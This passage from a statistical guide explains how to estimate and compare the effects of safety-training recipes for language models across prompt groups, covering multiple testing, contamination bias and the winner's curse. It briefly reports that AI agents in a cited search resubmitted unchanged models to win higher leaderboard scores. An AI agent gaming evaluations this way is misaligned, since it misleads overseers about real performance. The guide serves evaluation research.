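- Prompts that the baseline answered: μ̂_k(x) − Y

Regressing each set of differences on the prompts' features gives two estimates of the same effect, τ̂⁽ᵏ⁾ from recipe k's prompts and τ̂⁽⁰⁾ from the baseline's. The learner averages them, using the propensities as weights:

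τ̂_k(x) = [r_k(x) × τ̂⁽ᵏ⁾(x) + r_0(x) × τ̂⁽⁰⁾(x)] / [r_k(x) + r_0(x)]

With linear regression, these extra steps don't change the estimate. On recipe k's prompts, regressing Y on the features gives recipe k's coefficients. Regressing the baseline model's predictions on the same features gives back the baseline's coefficients, because those predictions are already a linear function of the features. The first estimate is therefore the difference between the two sets of coefficients, which is the T-learner's estimate. The second estimate is the same, and so is any weighted average of the two. The naive X-learner therefore has the T-learner's error bound, which grows as more arms share a fixed number of prompts.

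### Whether the other arms' data help

The full X-learner also uses the prompts that the other recipes answered. Acharki and colleagues write that it "clearly outperforms" the naive version. Their scores on the three simulated datasets, which have ten or thirteen treatments, give a more mixed picture (lower is better):

| Data and prediction method | Naive | Full, separate outcome models | Full, shared outcome model |
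|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, XGBoost | 0.060 | 0.063 | 0.033 |
| Linear, forest | 0.037 | 0.045 | 0.061 |
| Curved, XGBoost | 0.190 | 0.167 | 0.172 |
| Curved, forest | 0.336 | 0.302 | 0.332 |
| Wells, XGBoost | 0.102 | 0.142 | 0.094 |
| Wells, forest | 0.143 | 0.173 | 0.211 |

With XGBoost and a shared outcome model, the full version performs best on all three datasets. With random forests, the naive version outperforms both full versions on two of the three. The paper doesn't report how much these scores would vary between simulated datasets, so a difference as small as the one between 0.102 and 0.094 could be due to chance.

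The naive version may also be at a disadvantage on the curved and wells data, where assignment was uneven. As printed, its formula gives more weight to the estimate that relies on the outcome model fitted to less data, whereas the original two-arm method of Künzel and colleagues does the opposite.

In a comparison of recipe k with the baseline, the other recipes' prompts can help only through the outcome models. If each arm has its own outcome model, the other recipes' responses don't help fit the model for recipe k or the baseline. A shared model can learn from those responses which prompts are hard under every recipe.

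What a shared model learns from the other arms helps only if it is correct. With linear regression, sharing a model lowered the full version's error from 0.010 to 0.003 on the linear data. It raised the error from 0.113 to 0.644 on the randomised curved data, where the linear S-learner also did badly. The accuracy lost by ignoring the other arms therefore depends on how much the recipes have in common and whether the outcome model can represent what they share.

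### How many false alarms to expect

Suppose all nine recipes do nothing, so that within each group, all ten arms (the recipes and the baseline) have the same failure rate. A test at the 5% level will give a false alarm one time in twenty. Comparing each recipe with the baseline in each of five groups takes 45 tests and yields about two false alarms on average. Comparing all 45 pairs of arms in each group takes 225 tests and yields about 11.

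A *family-wise* correction limits the chance of even one false alarm among all the tests. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. The table shows its effect in the role-play group, using the standard errors of 1.8 points for the full grid and 7.9 points for the sparse design.

| Tests | Standard errors needed | Smallest significant effect, full grid | Smallest significant effect, sparse | Chance of detecting a 5-point effect, full grid |
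|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 3.5 points | 15.5 points | 79% |
| 45 | 3.26 | 5.9 points | 25.8 points | 31% |
| 225 | 3.69 | 6.7 points | 29.2 points | 18% |

The baseline fails on only 20% of role-play prompts, so even a model that never failed on them would be 3.2 standard errors better than the baseline. After correcting for 45 tests, the sparse design could therefore hardly show that any recipe reduces these failures.

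Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and is never less powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026), which tests whether AI agents in a simulated company act only when the company's records permit it, applied Holm's method across the six models in its main comparisons.

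Zhao and Lin also looked at where the failures occurred, in an analysis they labelled exploratory. Agents took restricted actions in 10.3% of runs when the deciding record was missing and in 3.5% when it explicitly denied permission. Four of the 27 tasks accounted for 61 of the 100 restricted actions taken without the record, and leaving those tasks out cut the gap between the two rates from 6.8 percentage points to 1.8. They picked the four tasks after seeing the results, so the pattern needs to be tested on new data, like any group found by search.

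A *false-discovery* correction is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the results the developer declares significant. The usual version, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most 5% × i divided by the number of tests. It then accepts the results with the i smallest p-values. If ten of the 45 p-values are below 0.01, all ten pass, because the limit for the tenth is 0.011. Bonferroni would accept only those below 0.0011.

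False-discovery control suits a search for promising recipes, since later tests can weed out a few mistakes. A developer who plans to announce that a recipe works in a particular group has more reason to use a family-wise correction.

Neither correction is a good way to check for harm. After a Bonferroni correction for 45 tests, a recipe that raises failures by 5 points in one group would go undetected 69% of the time, even in the full grid. The developer can instead set the largest tolerable increase, say 3 points, and approve a recipe only if the 95% upper limit on its increase is below that in every group. This rule needs no correction for the number of groups, because a recipe whose true increase is too large in one group would still have to pass that group's test, which happens at most about 5% of the time. The number of recipes still matters, because testing more harmful recipes makes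 it more likely that at least one is approved.

### Errors from a shared baseline

The nine comparisons share one baseline, so they are not independent evidence. An unlucky set of baseline answers or an unlucky baseline training run shifts all nine. In the sparse design, if the baseline fails on 12 of its 40 role-play prompts instead of the expected eight, every recipe looks 10 points better on those prompts than it is.

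When all arms have similar failure rates and equal numbers of prompts, the errors in any two of these comparisons have a correlation of 0.5. The correlation is also 0.5 in a full grid if every pair of models is equally correlated, because all the paired differences subtract the same baseline answers.

Sharing a baseline doesn't change the average number of false alarms, but it makes them tend to occur together. If the recipes do nothing, nine independent tests in one group would produce at least one false alarm 37% of the time. With a shared baseline, this happens about 27% of the time, but with more false alarms on average when it does. So if three recipes all appear to beat the baseline in the same group, the cause may be one unlucky set of baseline answers.

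Arawjo warns that common corrections such as Bonferroni's can be too conservative when comparisons share test items, because the results are strongly dependent. Dunnett's test, designed for comparing several treatments with one control, accounts for the shared control. For nine comparisons in one group, it lowers the threshold only slightly, from 2.77 standard errors to 2.69.

Giving the baseline a larger share of the prompts reduces both the error in each comparison and the error that comparisons have in common. As with training runs, the best share for the baseline is √K times each recipe's. The T-learner's variance within a group is then (√K + 1)²σ²/n, compared with 2(K + 1)σ²/n for equal shares. With nine recipes, the variance falls from 20σ²/n to 16σ²/n, and the correlation between two comparisons falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

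Comparisons between recipes pay for this, because each recipe now gets a twelfth of the prompts instead of a tenth:

| How the developer uses n prompts | Recipe against baseline | Recipe against recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Nine separate tests, each with its own baseline sample | 36σ²/n | 36σ²/n |
| One test with equal shares | 20σ²/n | 20σ²/n |
| One test with a triple share for the baseline | 16σ²/n | 24σ²/n |

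Running nine separate tests is the most wasteful option because half of all the prompts go to the baseline. Teams that evaluate their own recipes independently may do this without noticing. A larger baseline sample makes sense while the developer is deciding which recipes help at all, and equal shares make more sense once the developer is comparing recipes with each other. In a full grid, the developer doesn't have to choose how large the baseline's share should be.

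### Pooling all the recipes

One tempting way to avoid dozens of tests is to combine the nine recipes into a single "safety-trained" arm and compare that with the baseline. Heiler and Knaus (2022), in *Effect or Treatment Heterogeneity?*, show what such a comparison measures. If assignment within each group is as good as random, the pooled effect is

τ_pooled(x) = Σ_k share_k(x) × τ_k(x)

where share_k(x) is recipe k's share of the safety-trained responses in that group. The pooled effect can differ between groups because the recipes' effects differ or because their shares do.

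Suppose recipe A lowers the failure rate by 20 points in every group of prompts and recipe B does nothing. In one group, A's model gave 80% of the safety-trained responses, and in another it gave 20%. Pooling the two recipes gives an effect of −16 points in the first group and −4 points in the second. The developer might conclude that safety training works four times as well on the first kind of prompt, although neither recipe's effect differs between the groups.

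Pooling can also hide a real difference between groups. If A lowers failures by 20 points in a group where it has a 20% share, and by 5 points in a group where it has an 80% share, the pooled effect is −4 points in both.

Heiler and Knaus found this problem in data on people. Smoking during pregnancy appeared to reduce birth weight most among white mothers, partly because white mothers who smoked did so more heavily. Access to Job Corps, an American training programme, raised women's earnings less than men's. Holding the mix of vocational training the same for both sexes removed 73% of that difference.

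Equal shares in every group prevent the false differences, but the pooled effect is then an average over the recipes the developer happened to include. In the example, it would be −10 points, which is neither A's effect nor B's.

### Putting every recipe in one regression

An analyst could instead keep the recipes separate and fit one regression to the data from every arm, with a term for each prompt group and a term for each recipe. An S-learner without terms for combinations of group and recipe is a regression of this kind. *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2024) shows that each recipe's estimate can then include part of the other recipes' effects.

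This *contamination bias* can arise even if assignment within each group is random. The table shows an invented test of two recipes on 800 prompts. Its shares come from an example by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues that has two schools instead of two prompt groups.

| | Direct requests: failures | Role-play: failures |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40 of 200 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Recipe A | 4 of 20 (20%) | 36 of 180 (20%) |
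| Recipe B | 36 of 180 (20%) | 18 of 180 (10%) |

Recipe A has no effect in either group. Recipe B lowers the failure rate by 10 points on role-play and has no effect on direct requests. Yet the regression estimates that A raises the failure rate by 4.7 points.

The error starts with recipe B, because the regression includes only one effect for B across both groups. The estimate of that effect is −2.9 points, which is too weak for role-play. The regression fits the rest of B's improvement there by lowering the estimate for the whole role-play group, so the baseline's fitted failure rate is 14.7% instead of 20%. The baseline has only 40 role-play prompts, too few to keep the estimate near 20%. Recipe A's 180 role-play prompts fail at the true rate of 20%, which is above the fitted baseline, so A appears to do harm.

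In general, the estimate for recipe A has two parts:

estimate for A = Σ_g w_g × τ_A(g) + Σ_g c_g × τ_B(g)

The weights w_g on A's own group effects add up to one. The contamination weights c_g on B's group effects add up to zero, so B would contribute nothing to A's estimate if it had the same effect in every group. Here c_g is about 0.47 for direct requests and −0.47 for role-play. B's effect is 0 points on direct requests and −10 points on role-play, which adds about 4.7 points to A's estimate.

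The bias disappears when each arm's share of prompts is the same in every group. B's success on role-play would still distort the fitted level for that group, but the distortion would affect A and the baseline equally and cancel when the developer subtracts one from the other. A full grid meets this condition, and so does a sparse test that gives the baseline a triple share in every group. The bias can return if many scores are missing for one arm in one group.

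Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues looked for contamination bias in nine published studies. They found it in two of three observational studies of racial disparities and in none of six randomised trials. One of the trials was Project STAR, which randomly assigned kindergarten pupils within each school to a small class, a regular class or a regular class with a full-time teaching aide. The share of pupils in each class type differed between schools, so bias was possible, but it was close to zero. They attribute this to contamination weights that varied little, rather than to similar effects across schools. The weights would vary more in a log where each model mostly handles certain kinds of prompt, so the bias could be larger.

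Letting every recipe have a separate effect in each group removes the bias. In the example, this compares 20% with 20% in each group and correctly gives an effect of zero for A. The developer can then average the group effects using the relevant traffic shares. This approach needs enough prompts from every arm in every group, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues note that it can be very imprecise where overlap is poor.

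Another remedy is to fit a separate regression comparing each recipe with the baseline, leaving out the other recipes' data. Recipe B then can't contaminate A's estimate. But each regression gives more weight to the groups where both of its arms have many prompts, so estimates for different recipes are not comparable. With the shares in the table, role-play gets 64% of the weight in A's regression and 26% in B's. If both recipes lowered role-play failures by 10 points and changed nothing else, the estimates would be −6.4 points for A and −2.6 for B. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues therefore also offer a weighted regression that applies one set of group weights to every arm.

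### When pairwise verdicts form a cycle

A set of pairwise verdicts can also fail to produce a ranking, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. This can't happen with failure rates measured on the same prompts, because the difference between A and C is always the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C. It can happen when each pair is compared on different prompts. Suppose three recipes have these failure rates:

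| | Recipe A | Recipe B | Recipe C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Code or data formats | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Dual-use questions | 10% | 15% | 5% |

If one team compares recipes A and B on role-play prompts, another compares B and C on code, and a third compares C and A on dual-use questions, A wins the first comparison, B the second and C the third. All three results are correct, but each recipe fails on 10% of prompts overall if the three groups of prompts are equally large.

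Head-to-head voting can produce a cycle even when every comparison uses the same prompts. The numbers in the table represent harm scores for responses to three prompts, where lower is better. A judge who always picks the less harmful response prefers A to B on two prompts, B to C on two, and C to A on two. The judge has made no mistake, but counting wins discards the size of each difference. A cycle is impossible if responses are rated only safe or unsafe and ties are not counted, because the margin of victory then equals the difference in the number of failures.

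Some judges are also inconsistent about a single prompt. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025), language models compared responses to ordinary instructions, with each pair shown in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among three models violated transitivity on 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the models were close in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's did so on 21% to 23%, whether or not the models were close. Both judges are old, and a stronger one may be more consistent. But recipes that start from the same model may be close in quality, and that is when GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent.

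These inconsistencies mostly averaged out over the full set of instructions. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models, though a few appeared when they showed the judge each pair only once, in a random order. The ranking still depended on which model served as the common opponent, so a developer who ranks recipes by how often each one beats the baseline could get a different order by choosing another baseline.

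Xu and colleagues instead compared every model with every other and turned the results into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. This raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. For ten arms and 2,000 prompts, comparing every pair in both orders would take 180,000 judgements, while grading each response separately takes 20,000. The ratings also always form a single order, so a real cycle like the one in the table would not show up in them. Fitting separate ratings for each prompt group would reveal it.

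Pairwise significance tests can give results that seem contradictory. Suppose recipes A, B and C fail on 8%, 10% and 12% of 400 shared prompts, and each difference has a standard error of 1.5 points. A is not significantly different from B, nor B from C, but A is significantly better than C. Calling the first two pairs "equal" would imply that A and C are equal too. Reporting the differences with their confidence intervals avoids this contradiction.

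### When pairwise differences are enough

In a full grid with each response graded separately, a developer comparing a recipe with the baseline usually only needs to subtract the baseline's failure rate from the recipe's. Leaving the other arms out of the calculation loses nothing, unless the developer has good reason to pull the estimated effects of similar recipes towards each other. The shared baseline and the number of tests still affect how the developer should interpret the results.

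Simple differences within each group remain unbiased under sparse assignment, provided the assignment is random. They are adequate if each arm has enough prompts, or if the recipes are so different that a shared outcome model would gain little from pooling their data. Forty prompts per arm are too few to estimate a 10-point effect this way. In that case, a shared model is worth using if it predicts held-out responses better than each arm's own average in the group.

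## Choosing recipes from the estimates and checking the choice

A developer who knows each recipe's failure rate in each prompt group can release one model, trained with a single recipe, for all prompts. If different recipes do best in different groups, the developer can instead train one model on a blend of the recipes or send each kind of prompt to a different model.

Mixing the training data of recipes A and B creates a new recipe. The resulting model may not be as safe as A's on one group of prompts and as safe as B's on another, because both sets of examples change the same weights. The separate results are a reason to try the blend, but the developer still has to train and test it.

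Some recipes do help with every kind of failure. In one part of their study of automated research, Chen and colleagues had twelve AI agents spend a week fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model to reduce ten kinds of failure at once. Of the 340 versions they scored, 116 improved on all ten.

### What tailoring is worth

Suppose that direct requests make up 80% of prompts and role-play makes up 20%, and that two recipes have these failure rates:

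| | Direct requests | Role-play | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe A for everything | 5% | 20% | 8.0% |
| Recipe B for everything | 8% | 6% | 7.6% |
| A for direct requests, B for role-play | 5% | 6% | 5.2% |

A perfect split of the prompts prevents almost a third of the failures that remain with the better single recipe. The gain exists only because a different recipe is better in each group. If B were better in both, the developer would use it everywhere, however much its effect varied between them.

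To split the prompts, software has to recognise each prompt's group before any model answers. If it sends a share e of each group to the wrong model, the overall failure rate is (5.2 + 5.2e)%. With 10% of prompts misdirected, the rate is 5.7%. With about 46% misdirected, splitting the prompts is no better than using B alone.

Wrongly sending a direct request to B's model raises the chance of failure by 3 percentage points, while wrongly sending a role-play prompt to A's model raises it by 14. The software should therefore choose B's model if the probability that a prompt is role-play is above 3/17, or about 18%.

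Attackers may also learn to disguise their prompts. If every role-play prompt were classified as a direct request, the failure rate would be 8.0%, higher than with B alone. Even without attackers, the gain from routing can be small. Frick and colleagues' best router beat the best single model by only 0.1 points on questions with objective answers.

### Limiting the harm to any group

The choice between A and B depends on the mix of prompts. A has the lower average failure rate when direct requests exceed about 82% of traffic. At 90%, A's model would fail on 6.5% of prompts and B's on 7.8%.

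A developer might still refuse to release any model that fails on more than 10% of prompts in any group. This limit rules out A and raises the average failure rate by 1.3 points with the 90% mix, but it protects the developer if role-play becomes more common or attackers discover that it works.

A limit of this kind determined which version Chen and colleagues chose in their search on the 32-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring version was safer than the one they chose on nine of the ten kinds of failure, but they rejected it because it refused harmless requests more often than the original model did. Excessive refusals were among the reasons for 69 of the 73 rejections.

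The wording of the limit also matters. Chen and colleagues ran separate searches on smaller models, one for each kind of failure, and rejected a method if it made the model significantly worse at general tasks. The winning methods all lowered scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and in five searches the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. They passed because the test could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. A rule requiring evidence that the drop is smaller than some limit would have rejected them.

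### The winner's curse

The recipe with the best measured result is often a good one that was also lucky, so its measured benefit is too large on average. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*.

Suppose all nine recipes in the running example do nothing, so that every model fails on 20% of role-play prompts. With 40 separate prompts per arm, each measured failure rate has a standard error of 6.3 points. The lowest of nine such rates is on average 1.49 standard errors below the true rate. The best-looking recipe therefore seems about 9 points better than it is, which is almost the whole effect of the good recipe in the original example.

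In the full grid, all the models answer the same 400 prompts. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, half of the variance is shared and doesn't affect their ranking. The remaining noise then has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and the winner seems about 2 points better than it is.

The bias is smaller when the recipes really differ. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for it:

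average overstatement = κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the recipes' true effects, e is the noise that is specific to each recipe, and κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are recipes (1.49 for nine). The baseline's own error is missing because it averages zero on fresh prompts. With a true spread of 5 points, the formula gives roughly:

| Winner's lead over the average recipe | 40 separate prompts per arm | Full grid of 400 prompts |
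|---|---|---|
| Measured | 12.0 points | 7.7 points |
| Real | 4.6 points | 7.1 points |
| Luck | 7.4 points | 0.6 points |

Even with 40 prompts per arm, picking the recipe with the best estimate is much better than picking at random, but it would be a mistake to promise a 12-point lead.

Tailoring makes the problem worse because it picks a winner in every group. Suppose the nine recipes do nothing. In the full grid, the five group winners would each seem about 2 points better than they are, while the best recipe over all 2,000 prompts would seem only about 1 point better. Tailoring would therefore appear to be about 1 point better than using that one recipe for every prompt. In the sparse design, this false gain would be about 5 points.

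Hu and Tang measured the curse in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for a task and kept a new version if it scored higher on a small test set. The researchers also scored the final instructions on 600 other questions. When the test set had 16 questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on it than on the other questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

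When Qwen3.5-4B started from instructions that were already good, the reported gains for the versions chosen with 16 questions were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but the real changes were −2.2 and 0.0. These experiments changed instructions rather than training and measured accuracy rather than safety, but a developer who keeps adjusting a recipe against the same test prompts would face the same problem. The formula doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a fresh test set for each choice.

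### Measuring the winner again

A simple way to remove the bias is to choose the recipe on one half of the prompts and measure it on the other half. But choosing on only half the data makes a wrong choice more likely.

Suppose one recipe is truly 3 points better than another, and the full grid estimates the difference with a standard error of 1.8 points. The developer picks the wrong recipe about 5% of the time using all 400 prompts and about 12% of the time using 200.

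Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, treat the error in the winner's reported value separately from *regret*, the amount lost by picking something other than the best option. They simulated several corrections, including *cross-fitting*, which picks a winner on each half of the data, measures it on the other half and averages the two results. On data modelled on a commercial testing platform, cross-fitting gave the least biased value for the winner, but picking the option with the highest score on all the data gave the lowest regret.

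Cross-fitting is less useful to a developer who must release one model, because the two halves of the data may lead to different recipes, and the average then describes neither. A developer who can write new prompts can do better by choosing a recipe on all the existing data and then measuring it on the new prompts. For the role-play group, 400 new prompts answered by the winner and the baseline would take 800 responses and give a standard error of about 1.8 points.

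The new test set has to be large enough to measure the gain accurately. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 questions not used in the selection. This removed the bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points, but that was still as large as a typical gain.

If new prompts aren't available, the developer can shrink the estimates with the formula for partial pooling across groups, which also works across recipes. In the sparse example with a true spread of 5 points, the weight is 25/(25 + 40), or 0.38, which reduces the winner's measured lead of 12.0 points to 4.6, its average true lead. Berman and colleagues found that shrinkage gave the smallest mean squared error on the platform data, but they note that it can underrate an option that is far better than the rest.

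Shrinking the recipes' estimates towards their common mean can't correct an error that they all share, such as one from an unlucky set of baseline answers. In 151 of Hu and Tang's runs with 16 test questions, shrinkage removed most of the average overstatement, but average errors in individual settings still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points.

These methods are meant to give an honest estimate, but they don't necessarily lead to better choices in a long search. Hu and Tang tried accepting a new version only if it won on both halves of the test questions. The final results were 1.6 points worse on average than when they accepted any improvement, with a standard error of 1.2 points.

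Testing on new prompts also can't show whether a training run was lucky. If nine equally good recipes each get one run, and runs vary by the 2.1 points that Chang and colleagues found between safety-training seeds, the best model will be about 3 points better than its recipe's average. It will keep that lead on new prompts, so the developer also has to retrain the winner and the baseline with new seeds.

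A choice of recipes tailored to groups of prompts needs another check when the base model changes. Chang and colleagues found that when two jailbreak templates' success rates against a given model differed by 10 to 20 points, a new pretraining run reversed their order 25.3% of the time, compared with 2.2% for a new safety-training seed.

### A search through 1,601 training methods

Chen and colleagues' August 2026 study shows that a large search can be productive but its winner hard to interpret. For each of the ten kinds of failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and saw one another's results on a leaderboard. Each method's score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closed on three to five benchmarks.

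The researchers also collected training ideas for seven of the failures from 28 experienced researchers. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 methods. Chen and colleagues warn that this score is "biased upwards by taking a maximum over noisy evaluations". If 150 methods were equally good, the top score would be about 2.6 standard errors too high on average.

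Some of the agents tried to exploit this noise. A monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those cases an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a higher score. One agent called resubmitting "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of the flagged methods became a reported winner.

Tests outside the search provide the evidence that the winning methods work. On a benchmark that the agents never saw, the top method beat the original model for all ten failures. The researchers then used this benchmark to pick one of the leading methods for further testing, so it was no longer an independent test of that method.

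The next test was not used to choose the recipes. An AI auditor invented new scenarios and talked to the model for one, three or five turns, and a judge rated the model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10. Models trained with the chosen recipes did better than the original models for almost every failure and conversation length. The recipes also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

For two of the failures, the researchers audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard (lower scores are safer):

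| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method at the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The winning methods were hardly safer than those near the middle, as we would expect if much of the order at the top were due to luck. Chen and colleagues suggest other explanations, such as a limit on how safe these small models can become. Four methods per failure are too few to tell which explanation is right.

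A method can also score best because it suits one benchmark. When the researchers scored a team of agents on a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model processes), the team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method widened the gap by 11.9% and closed 2.0% of it, respectively. The new prompts for checking a winner should therefore come from different sources, since more prompts from the same benchmark would not have revealed the problem.

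### Why the search doesn't match recipes to failures

The ten winners can't show which training method suits which failure, because the researchers studied each failure on a different target model: deception on Gemma-2-2B, jailbreaks on Phi-4-mini and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) on Qwen3.5-2B. If one method works on deception and another on sycophancy, the cause could be the failure, the model or the benchmarks.

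The study also reports that the agents mostly proposed one type of method for each failure. For sycophancy, 98% of proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. These percentages don't measure how well the methods worked. Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to the published literature, and the agents could also copy one another from the leaderboard.

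There is some evidence that results influenced the proposals. On jailbreaks and overconfident answers, the agents switched to preference optimisation after it scored better than ordinary fine-tuning, but each comparison involved only one model.

An experiment on sycophancy, which repeated the search under different restrictions, comes closer to isolating a method's effect. With ordinary fine-tuning and any data the agents could construct, the best method closed 4.5% of the gap. Also allowing a penalty that keeps the model's word probabilities close to the original model's raised this to 18.7%, and a search without these restrictions reached 26.4%. Each figure is the best result of a single search, so luck affects all three, but the difference between the first two is large. The experiment doesn't show whether the penalty would help as much with deception.

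Matching methods with failures would require training the same models with the same methods and testing every trained model for every failure. The ten searches used five target models, so applying all ten winning methods to each model would take 50 training runs. At half an hour each, the runs would take 25 hours on one graphics processor, or 75 hours with three seeds, plus time for testing. The developer could then read the group effects from the full grid of methods, models and failures.

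### Checking an effect model on a held-out grid

An outcome model can predict gains that don't exist, even when assignment is random and the developer splits the data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which the model is accurate overall, yet the treatment it ranks highest has no benefit. Choosing the highest prediction selects the region where data are sparse and the model's errors are largest. A developer who uses a model to choose among untested blends of recipes runs the same risk.

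Acharki and colleagues point out that the standard measures of predictive accuracy don't work for treatment effects in observational data, because such data show only one outcome per unit. But after fitting the effect model, a developer can test it by giving new prompts to both the recipe's model and the baseline, and comparing each predicted effect with the paired difference D.

One way to do this is to sort the new prompts by predicted effect and divide them into equal parts. In this invented example, each of five parts has 400 prompts:

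| Part | Average predicted effect | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −15 points | −12.5 points |
| 2 | −12 points | −10.5 points |
| 3 | −10 points | −9.5 points |
| 4 | −8 points | −9.5 points |
| 5 | −5 points | −8.0 points |

The average prediction is right, but the effect varies less than the model predicts. A straight line through the five results has a slope of 0.42, with a standard error of 0.24 if each measured effect has a standard error of 1.8 points. The slope would be 1 if the predictions were perfect and 0 if they were unrelated to which prompts benefit. The developer should shrink the predicted differences between prompts by more than half, and has only weak evidence that those differences are real.

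The developer can also compare the effect model's mean squared error with that of a single average effect for all prompts. The improvement will look tiny even if the model is perfect, because most of the error comes from randomness in which prompts fail. For example, if the true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points and D has a variance of 0.13 around them, perfect predictions reduce the mean squared error only from 0.1325 to 0.13. This improvement would be about three times its standard error with 2,000 new prompts, but only 1.4 times its standard error with 400.

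A held-out grid also makes it easy to test a rule for sending prompts to different models. For each new prompt, the developer looks up the outcome for the model the rule would choose. The developer then averages these outcomes and compares the result with that of the best single model on the same prompts. In a random sparse test of ten models, by contrast, only about one prompt in ten would have an answer from the chosen model.

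The held-out data should match the intended use. If the rule has to work on new role-play templates, the check should use only templates that were not in the fitting data. If the developer keeps revising the model after looking at results on the held-out grid, that grid becomes part of the selection and the next check needs new prompts.

### When stopping early saves responses

A developer can generate fewer responses by stopping a test once the estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that does this. By default, it stops testing a group when the 97% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) is narrower than a chosen width. It can also stop repeating one prompt while continuing with others.

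Pilditch tried the tool on nine evaluations of about 200 questions, each asked ten times, with a target width of 5 points. It would have cut the number of planned answers by 57% to 97%, and scores from the shortened tests differed from the full scores by 0.6 points on average. For tests scored as right or wrong, the reduction was 59% to 84%.

Early stopping would save fewer prompts in a grid with one answer per prompt. At a failure rate of 10%, an interval 5 points wide takes about 680 prompts, so a group of 400 would never reach that width. At 2%, it takes about 150. Early stopping therefore saves the most prompts where failures are rare, but stopping too soon is also most dangerous there because the worst failures may not have appeared yet.

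Pilditch's tool requires an interval five times narrower when the measured rate is below 1%. This stricter requirement applies only near zero because the tool was designed to detect rare successes at difficult tasks. A developer who uses it for safety should therefore count failures as 1. If safe answers count as 1, a model that almost never fails scores close to 100%, and the stricter requirement doesn't apply.

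The method assumes that the prompts within a group are interchangeable and arrive in random order. If the easy prompts come first, the test can stop before it reaches the hard ones. The software that Pilditch's tool works with doesn't shuffle prompts by default. The intervals can also be too narrow. In one simulation, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so about 80% of the time.

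The developer should stop all the arms in a group together, so that they still share the same prompts, and should decide when to stop by how precisely the difference is estimated, not by whether the recipe is ahead. Testing for significance at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, and stopping at the first significant result, raises the chance of a false alarm to about 14%. It also tends to end the comparison when chance has inflated the recipe's measured lead.

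Early stopping makes most sense when each response is expensive to generate or grade, as with long tasks for AI agents or human grading. It doesn't address variation between training runs, so some of the savings may be better spent on training again with the chosen recipe.

### Judging a claim about one group

These questions help with a claim such as "our recipe reduces failures on role-play prompts":

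- Did the developer name the group before seeing the results, or confirm the effect on new prompts?
- How many recipes and groups did the developer compare, and does the reported figure come from the data used to pick the winner?
- How many times did the developer train each recipe?
- Did both models answer the same prompts, with the same system prompt, settings and number of attempts?
- How many failures were there in each arm, and how many separate templates did the prompts come from?
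- Did people check the judge's labels for both models within that group?
- Did the recipe's training data contain the test prompts or close copies of them?
- If the claim is that the recipe helps this group *more* than others, did the developer test the difference between the groups?
- What happened to wrongful refusals and to failures in the other groups?
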